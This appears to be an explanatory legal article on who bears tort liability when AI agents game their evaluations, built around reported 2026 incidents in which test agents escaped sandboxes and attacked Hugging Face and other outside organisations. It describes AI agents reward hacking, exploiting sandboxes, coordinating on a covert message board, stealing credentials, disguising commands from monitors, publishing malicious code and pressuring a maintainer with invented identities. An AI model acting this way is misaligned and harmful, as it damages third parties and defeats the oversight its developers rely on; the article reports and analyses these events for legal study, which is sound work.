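# Legal responsibility when an AI model games its evaluation

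## What it means to game an evaluation, and the legal rules that could apply

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their models before selling them, and often during training. Such a test, or evaluation, gives the model a task and scores the result, usually automatically. Many of the models tested are now agents, which use software tools and work through long tasks without a person directing each step. Some get high scores in ways the task's designers did not intend, and in 2026 several broke into outside companies' systems during tests. If such conduct causes a loss, a court may have to decide who pays. In the United States, the court would rely mostly on tort law, the rules on compensation for harm outside contract. Judges made most of those rules for people and ordinary goods.

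### Reward hacking, sandbox exploitation and sandbagging

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The name comes from model training, where the score is called the "reward". Developers set the model a task with an automatic score, known as a training environment, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

OpenAI gave a clear example in its August 2026 technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During training, OpenAI had told an agent to recreate a software library (a reusable package of code) without access to the original. The agent could feed inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. A programmer would use those outputs to work out how the library behaved. The agent instead found a gap in the set-up that let it reach the original,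 and it submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

A lawyer for an injured party would stress that OpenAI's own scoring rewarded the copying. OpenAI's lawyer would reply that nobody at the company wanted it. The lawyer would also repeat OpenAI's own point that acceptable shortcuts are hard to distinguish from gaming in advance, because users often hope a capable agent will find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts.

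The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, gives a somewhat narrower definition. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that the task should not permit and it either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute does not use the word to imply an intent to deceive. Every model it tested for this behaviour sometimes attempted it. A court would find it easier to judge whether a model broke an explicit rule than whether it went against a designer's unstated intention, and may hold the failure to write the rule down against the developer.

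Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that developers could not eliminate reward hacking altogether. In their analysis, the quality of a piece of work has N aspects, and the evaluation measures only K of them, with K smaller than N. The designer gives aspect *i* the weight *wᵢ*. The trained model behaves as though an unmeasured aspect had the smaller weight (1 − λ)*wᵢ*, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives its behaviour in place of the designer's real aim. A measured aspect gets an extra λ*rᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is its weight in the scoring. Because effort is finite, the model shifts some of it from unmeasured aspects to measured ones. Giving the model more tools worsens the problem, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks, and ten tools make 45 pairs.

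The proof is more useful for showing that distortion was foreseeable than for assigning blame. If some distortion always remains, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised by it. But the theorem doesn't specify how large the distortion will be, and a developer can reduce it by lowering λ or measuring more aspects of the task. Neglecting an unmeasured aspect of a task also doesn't amount to breaking into someone's computer.

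That more drastic conduct usually involves a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems. Sandbox exploitation is a model's use of a flaw or gap in its test environment to reach something it was not meant to. In another of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular date and hour as the post's "updated" time. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained administrator rights and changed the time, and this kind of behaviour also earned a positive reward. Sandbox exploitation and reward hacking often coincide, as they did when the agent copied the library, but a model that writes the expected answers straight into a program has hacked the reward without leaving its sandbox.

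Sandbagging, by contrast, is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test, which hides what it can do. The evidence for it is thinner. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's note, reports a finding by the AI Security Institute that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to. The finding doesn't show how often a model would do so unprompted. "Gaming an evaluation" is the general term for all three kinds of conduct.

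### Three routes to harm

A gamed evaluation can injure people in three different ways, and the legal position changes with the route.

The most direct harm happens during the test, when the model gets out of its sandbox and damages an outsider, as happened to Hugging Face. The victim has no contract with the developer and never agreed to any risk. The model may not be for sale, either. OpenAI described the one that did most of the damage as a research prototype that it did not intend to release.

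Harm can also come through a false pass, where a developer releases an unsafe model because the model gamed the test that should have stopped it. Whether gaming makes the developer too cautious or too trusting depends on what the test measures. If a model steals the answers in a test of hacking skill, the developer will overrate that skill and, if anything, add more safeguards than the model needs. If it games a test of reliability or good conduct, the developer will trust it too much. Sandbagging on the hacking test is dangerous in the same way, because it makes a capable model look harmless. A person hurt after a false pass must also prove that an accurate result would have changed the decision to release the model.

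The third route is harm in use, when a released model carries a habit that training rewarded into customers' work. A business might ask an agent to repair its payroll program, and the agent might insert the figures that the program's checks look for without fixing the fault, so that the business later pays people incorrectly. Such harm can occur even if no test went wrong. The AI Security Institute also distinguishes the second and third routes, noting that unauthorised means can make an evaluation's result invalid and can cause harm in deployment.

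### Developer, evaluator and deployer

Three parties are involved in these events. The developer trains the model, the evaluator builds or runs its tests, and the deployer is the business that uses the model, such as a bank that has an agent answer its customers.

One firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI was both developer and evaluator when its agents reached Hugging Face, though it shared the evaluator's role with the outsiders who had created the set of tasks it was running. In other cases, separate bodies fill the roles. For its own test in July 2026, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave other companies' models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

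Such filters are part of a model's production safeguards, which are the instructions, filters and reviews that surround it when a developer offers it to customers. Evaluators often remove these safeguards to see the model's full capabilities. This means that whoever removed them may have had no part in training the model, and the developer that trained it may have had no control over the test.

### Negligence

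Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured party must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

Breach depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) illustrates the standard with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. A man built a haystack at the edge of his land, and his neighbour warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard. He said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned the neighbour's cottages, and the court held that following his own honest judgment did not excuse him. Common habit is no excuse either. Rane observes that a reasonable person does not text while driving, even though the average person may occasionally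 do so.

For a laboratory, the precautions in dispute would be measures such as a tighter sandbox, closer monitoring, or stopping a test after an early warning. The plaintiff must show that one of them was missing, that it would have prevented the loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. The claim may still fail for lack of recoverable damage. A near miss supports no claim for compensation, however careless the testing. A break-in can take up weeks of the victim's staff time without causing injury or property damage, and the economic loss rule limits tort claims for such purely financial loss.

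A model cannot be a defendant, so what went on inside it matters only as evidence. Rane would like researchers to train models to meet the reasonable person standard, but a court deciding a negligence claim would examine the people and firms that built, tested or used the model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that someone who delegates work to an AI agent could be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it.

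### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable without proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to sellers of defective products. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed the product rule in 1965 in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, a commercial seller of a dangerously defective product is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care and the victim never bought anything from the seller. The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school textbook.

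The rule applies only if the product has a defect, and the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove his car into a bicycle shop. Nothing suggested that the car was defective, so its maker was not liable.

What counts as a defect is the subject of section 2 of the products liability volume, issued in 1998, of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. A Restatement summarises the law and binds no court, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) reminded its clients at the time, but judges cite it constantly. Section 2 has three categories, and an electric kettle can illustrate them all:

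- A manufacturing defect is a departure of a unit from its intended design. One kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, shared by every unit made to that plan. Every kettle of the model has a lid that drops open when the user pours.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. The kettle's base is dangerous when wet, and the leaflet in the box omits the fact.

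How a defect is classified can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, which CALI reprints, the owner of a nearly new pickup truck hit two parked cars. The rear axle had come loose, and the parties disputed whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that finding, the jurors might have been faulting the design, and Texas law required proof of a safer alternative for a design defect.

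American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A kettle whose lid falls open when tipped, pouring boiling water over the user's hand, is defective under this test. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The kettle is defective under this test if a cheap catch on the lid would have prevented the scalds without spoiling the product.

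Section 2 follows the second approach. The plaintiff must point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical design, available at the time of sale, that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. States differ on this requirement. In Minnesota, a feasible alternative is not part of the plaintiff's basic case (Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*). The European Union's new directive on defective products does not require one either.

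Nobody wrote these rules with AI models in mind, and they fit loosely in several places. Every copy of a released model is the same, which points towards a design defect. Yet no developer plans for its model to game tests, so a plaintiff could also argue that the model departs from its intended design, which would be a manufacturing defect. The consumer expectations test depends on what an ordinary user would expect, but Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's model when the agents broke in. Sections 1 and 2 concern products that someone sells or distributes, and a research prototype in a laboratory is neither sold nor distributed.

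It is not settled whether a model is a product. Gabison and Xian describe software as having features of both goods and services, and courts usually assess harm from a service under negligence. In their view, agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. If courts agree, strict product liability would be least likely to apply to the most capable agents.

### The first lawsuits

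As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who must pay for harm from a gamed evaluation, though a private claim or a European court judgment could have gone unnoticed. The known suits over the Hugging Face break-in are recent, and they seek to change OpenAI's conduct more than to compensate anyone.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported the first of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, alleging unfair business practices and breaches of the state's computer crime law and seeking an injunction. The group also relies on a Californian statute, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'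 Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group describes OpenAI as both developer and deployer of the agents; OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The statute removes that defence, but a plaintiff suing in negligence would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a court to freeze development of the most advanced models at OpenAI and four other developers. When Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) the next day, no court had ruled on the request and no defendant had responded.

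California followed on 16 November with a suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The legal claims are public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large, and unlawful business practices, although the allegations sound like negligence. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

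In *Raine v. OpenAI*, listed in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case files, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide are suing in a Californian court for defective design and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT caused his death. A judgment might show whether California treats a chatbot as a product, but the case concerns a chatbot's effect on its user, and those claims do not involve a gamed test.

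## What happened in the 2026 testing incidents

A negligence claim against OpenAI would depend on what the company knew, and when, before its agents reached Hugging Face. The same question applies to Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, which also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had attacked people or companies not involved in the testing. Most of the evidence comes from the testers' own accounts, and no court has yet examined it.

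### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with production safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a store that OpenAI hosted inside its research network, and they used it to get out.

On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using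 the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access.

Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated work found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this incident to the July break-in. The incident would still hurt the company's defence if anyone at OpenAI noticed it at the time, because it showed that agents could reach Hugging Face and would use other people's credentials to do so.

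A month later the warnings were clearer. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

A plaintiff would probably value this fact more than anything else OpenAI has published, because the warning reached the people responsible for responding and they identified its source. OpenAI would answer that they had found activity inside its own network, with no sign of an outside victim. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. That may not help OpenAI much, because the law generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees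 learn through their work, and a different team had already seen agents online in May.

Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and on 5 and 6 July they closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again.

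The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Using exposed credentials and flaws in the company's software, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from one such process to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They also took users' private files, including one of 731 megabytes. They made changes in one private code repository and proposed merging them, but the changes never went live.

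The attack also involved platforms other than Hugging Face. The agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a customer's account at one platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They also took over a program that a customer was running on the platform of Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from it. OpenAI found no damage to Organization 1's own systems, and Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised.

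Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run that was attacking the company's own infrastructure. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

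Of the two models involved, the research prototype did most of the damage, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Customers can buy GPT-5.6, so a plaintiff who wanted product liability law to apply might focus on those acts. OpenAI would point out that the tested version lacked the safeguards that customers receive.

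### What METR and Redwood Research found

On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 discovered the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

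Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, which show that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. ExploitGym's creators did not intend to include unsolvable tasks.

Each task asked for a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves a successful break-in. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags they had generated.

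OpenAI describes the motive differently, as a search for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, and the disagreement may matter little in court. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. That could weaken a developer's claim that it could foresee a model looking up answers but not hundreds of agents organising research into a scorer. The agents also acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks, which makes it harder to blame an ambiguous instruction.

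The study also raises a problem of proof. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised the command it was running, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. A party relying on the transcripts would need an expert to explain how both statements can be true.

METR's study is good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careful. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR received about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models and no other payment. It acknowledges that some judgment calls in the drafting were influenced by a wish not to deter other companies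 from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Anthropic and Irregular

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began a review on 23 July of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next. Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs, as Anthropic disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

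All six runs used environments from Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Claude's task was to "capture the flag", which meant breaking into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieving a piece of secret information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the open internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had noticed. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

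The incidents differed in ways that would matter to a court:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. The code stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
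- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped once it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The earliest of these break-ins took place in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Victims who don't know about a break-in are unlikely to sue unless the tester tells them about it.

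The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The original search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it overlooked a batch. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. The four incidents took place across seven runs, all in environments that Irregular built.

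### Anthropic's change of view

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around a model, so on this account the model had behaved more or less reasonably in a badly configured test. It had been told that there was no internet, so it assumed that what it found was part of the exercise.

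Around the beginning of September, the company withdrew much of that. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The main evidence comes from experiments on Mythos 5, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the system was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the run, and these copies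 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that its statements might not match its internal state, though Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model, which Anthropic had credited in July with stopping by itself, continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

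The revision gives a plaintiff more to criticise. A fault in the harness supports a claim about how Anthropic and Irregular set up and checked a test. If the model was also at fault, the plaintiff can criticise its training too, and could cite the simulated replay in which newer Claude models took harmful actions substantially less often. Both explanations can be true because an injury can have more than one legal cause. Anthropic still believes that nothing would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

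Anthropic used the word "recklessness" to describe a model's behaviour, so it should not be read as a legal admission. In tort law, recklessness is a person's or company's conscious disregard of a serious risk, and it can expose a defendant to punitive damages. A plaintiff seeking those damages would have to show that people at the company knew of the risk and ignored it. The company had reported milder forms of both faults in documents published with earlier models, which the plaintiff could cite as initial evidence of that knowledge. But the company also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

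### Meta, and a second OpenAI case

Irregular's test environments were also involved in incidents at two other developers. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into a third party's service during a test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the victim's internal systems. Neither Meta nor the press has named the victim. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape.

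OpenAI had announced a similar case the day before. During a test with Irregular, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. A source told Axios that the environment had internet access to make the test realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the access was deliberate, the legal argument will be about what each company had told the other, rather than who should have checked for a misconfiguration. The companies' emails and contracts would then be the best evidence.

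Meta has published less than the others. In a letter of 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester asked the company for much of the information a plaintiff would want: the full instructions given to the model, whether the task was solvable, who approved the reduced safeguards, and whether anyone at Meta watched the test as it ran (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The senator asked for a reply by 7 September.

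### The AI Security Institute's test

The British institute had deliberately given the models under test internet access so that they could download tools. In late July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

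In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent people files and messages, some of which contained harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

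The agents used a connection that the institute had opened for them, so this was not sandbox exploitation. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also made the task seem to the agent impossible to solve within its scope, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

If someone had been hurt, the institute's own account would have given them a good deal of evidence for a claim. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The timing would also count against the institute, because the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations.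 In its favour, the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. As things stand, though, a claimant would struggle to prove any loss.

### The four cases side by side

The table covers the ExploitGym incident for OpenAI and all four incidents for Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Security Institute | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who built the environment** | OpenAI, using tasks written by outsiders | Irregular | The institute | Irregular |
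| **Who ran the test** | OpenAI | Anthropic | The institute | Irregular, for Meta |
| **Internet access** | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| **What the model was told** | To exploit a particular flaw in a target program | That it was in a simulation without internet access | To solve a hacking challenge, with no instruction to leave outsiders alone | Unclear; a senator asked Meta for the instructions |
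| **Safeguards off** | Hacking filters, production instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Hacking filters and misuse monitoring; safety training remained | The developers' hacking filters | Some; details unclear |
| **Who was harmed** | Hugging Face and some of its users; customers of two other platforms | Three organisations in the first three incidents; further third parties in the fourth | Nobody, as far as the institute could find | One unnamed company |

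Ciaran Martin, who founded and led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together cases with different causes. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. That description fits Anthropic, which found its incidents months later by reading old transcripts. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the weakness was in how the company responded to them.

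Expert opinion of this kind matters in a negligence case because a court may hear evidence about what careful testers do. But experts may disagree, and in the same article the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the institute's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". The institute describes open internet access and disabled filters as common in the field. That helps a defendant but doesn't settle the matter, since a whole industry can be careless.

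Much less is public about the losses than about the conduct. The testers mostly describe stolen data and unauthorised access, and an American court might treat the cost of dealing with these as purely financial loss. But Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, according to Anthropic's later assessment, and Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly altered its victim's systems. A claimant might present either as property damage, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

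### The legal response so far

Hugging Face said it did not plan to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million, as reported in The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company does not normally give up a legal claim by saying it does not plan to sue, so Hugging Face could still sue until the time limit runs out.

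Public officials acted before the victims did. On 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request covers notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Such a request is not an accusation, but a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties in any later lawsuit.

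Alabama's attorney general then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, in late August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). His office is examining whether the company's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Those laws are an indirect route, because Hugging Face was not harmed as OpenAI's customer. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

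Delaware's Department of Justice, which approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business in 2025, has now served its own investigative subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September with questions about the breach, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

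The findings of these inquiries could decide the suit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed in September. The group relies on a computer crime law that applies to anyone who accesses a system, or causes access to it, "knowingly and without permission", as Bot Mutiny reported. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's published chronology partly supports this. The company's staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing an internal system, and by 5 July that agents had taken control of it. The chronology does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that the agents had entered Hugging Face. A court might therefore find that OpenAI was careless without finding that it "knowingly" caused the access.

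In Europe, the main response has come from regulators. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

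Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests, and some argue that its research exemption excludes them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else whose systems the agents entered.

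## The view that gaming is a design defect

A person injured by a model's gaming would benefit considerably if a court treated the gaming as a design defect. The trial would focus more on the model and less on who at the developer ignored which alert. Every copy of the model would also have the same defect, so one plaintiff's evidence could help the next.

The argument for this view starts with the many choices a developer makes. The developer picks the tasks a model trains on, decides what earns a high score, writes the instructions that surround the model and sets how long the model may keep trying. Training turns those choices into weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and every customer gets the same weights. If a habit of gaming tests is in the weights, it is therefore part of the model's design, like a lid that fits loosely on every kettle because the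 kettle was designed that way.

### How training builds in the habit

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its agents' written reasoning from earlier training and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. But in one of the runs behind the research prototype, the model also probed and exploited its surroundings more often as training went on, and in cases like the mock social media task it was rewarded for this. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which models worked together through an official tool.

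A rise during training doesn't show which tasks caused it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence of the cause. The company trained one of its large models on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released behaved as badly. The two versions of the model differed only in the added training, so the environments probably caused the worse behaviour.

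Anthropic concludes from its wider experience that flawed environments are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". It counts an environment as flawed if a model can cheat in it or cannot solve it without cheating. A plaintiff would quote that conclusion. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that, in the same document, the company says it does not believe cheating in training is the only cause of its incidents. They would also point out that the experiment deliberately concentrated flawed environments and used another AI model to simulate the outside world.

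Developers can also inspect and undo what training has done, much as an engineer can revise a design. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It admits that some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

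The instructions and software around a model are also part of the design, and the evidence about them is more helpful to developers. OpenAI built a new test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. A plaintiff could argue that these instructions and software matter so much that leaving them weak is a design choice. OpenAI could argue that the product its customers receive is far safer than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that a court should judge the design it sells.

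### The objection that nobody designed the behaviour

No engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic wrote an instruction to cheat. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that developers may use this as a defence, arguing that a model's output does not come from any identifiable piece of programming, so there is no particular design choice for a court to examine.

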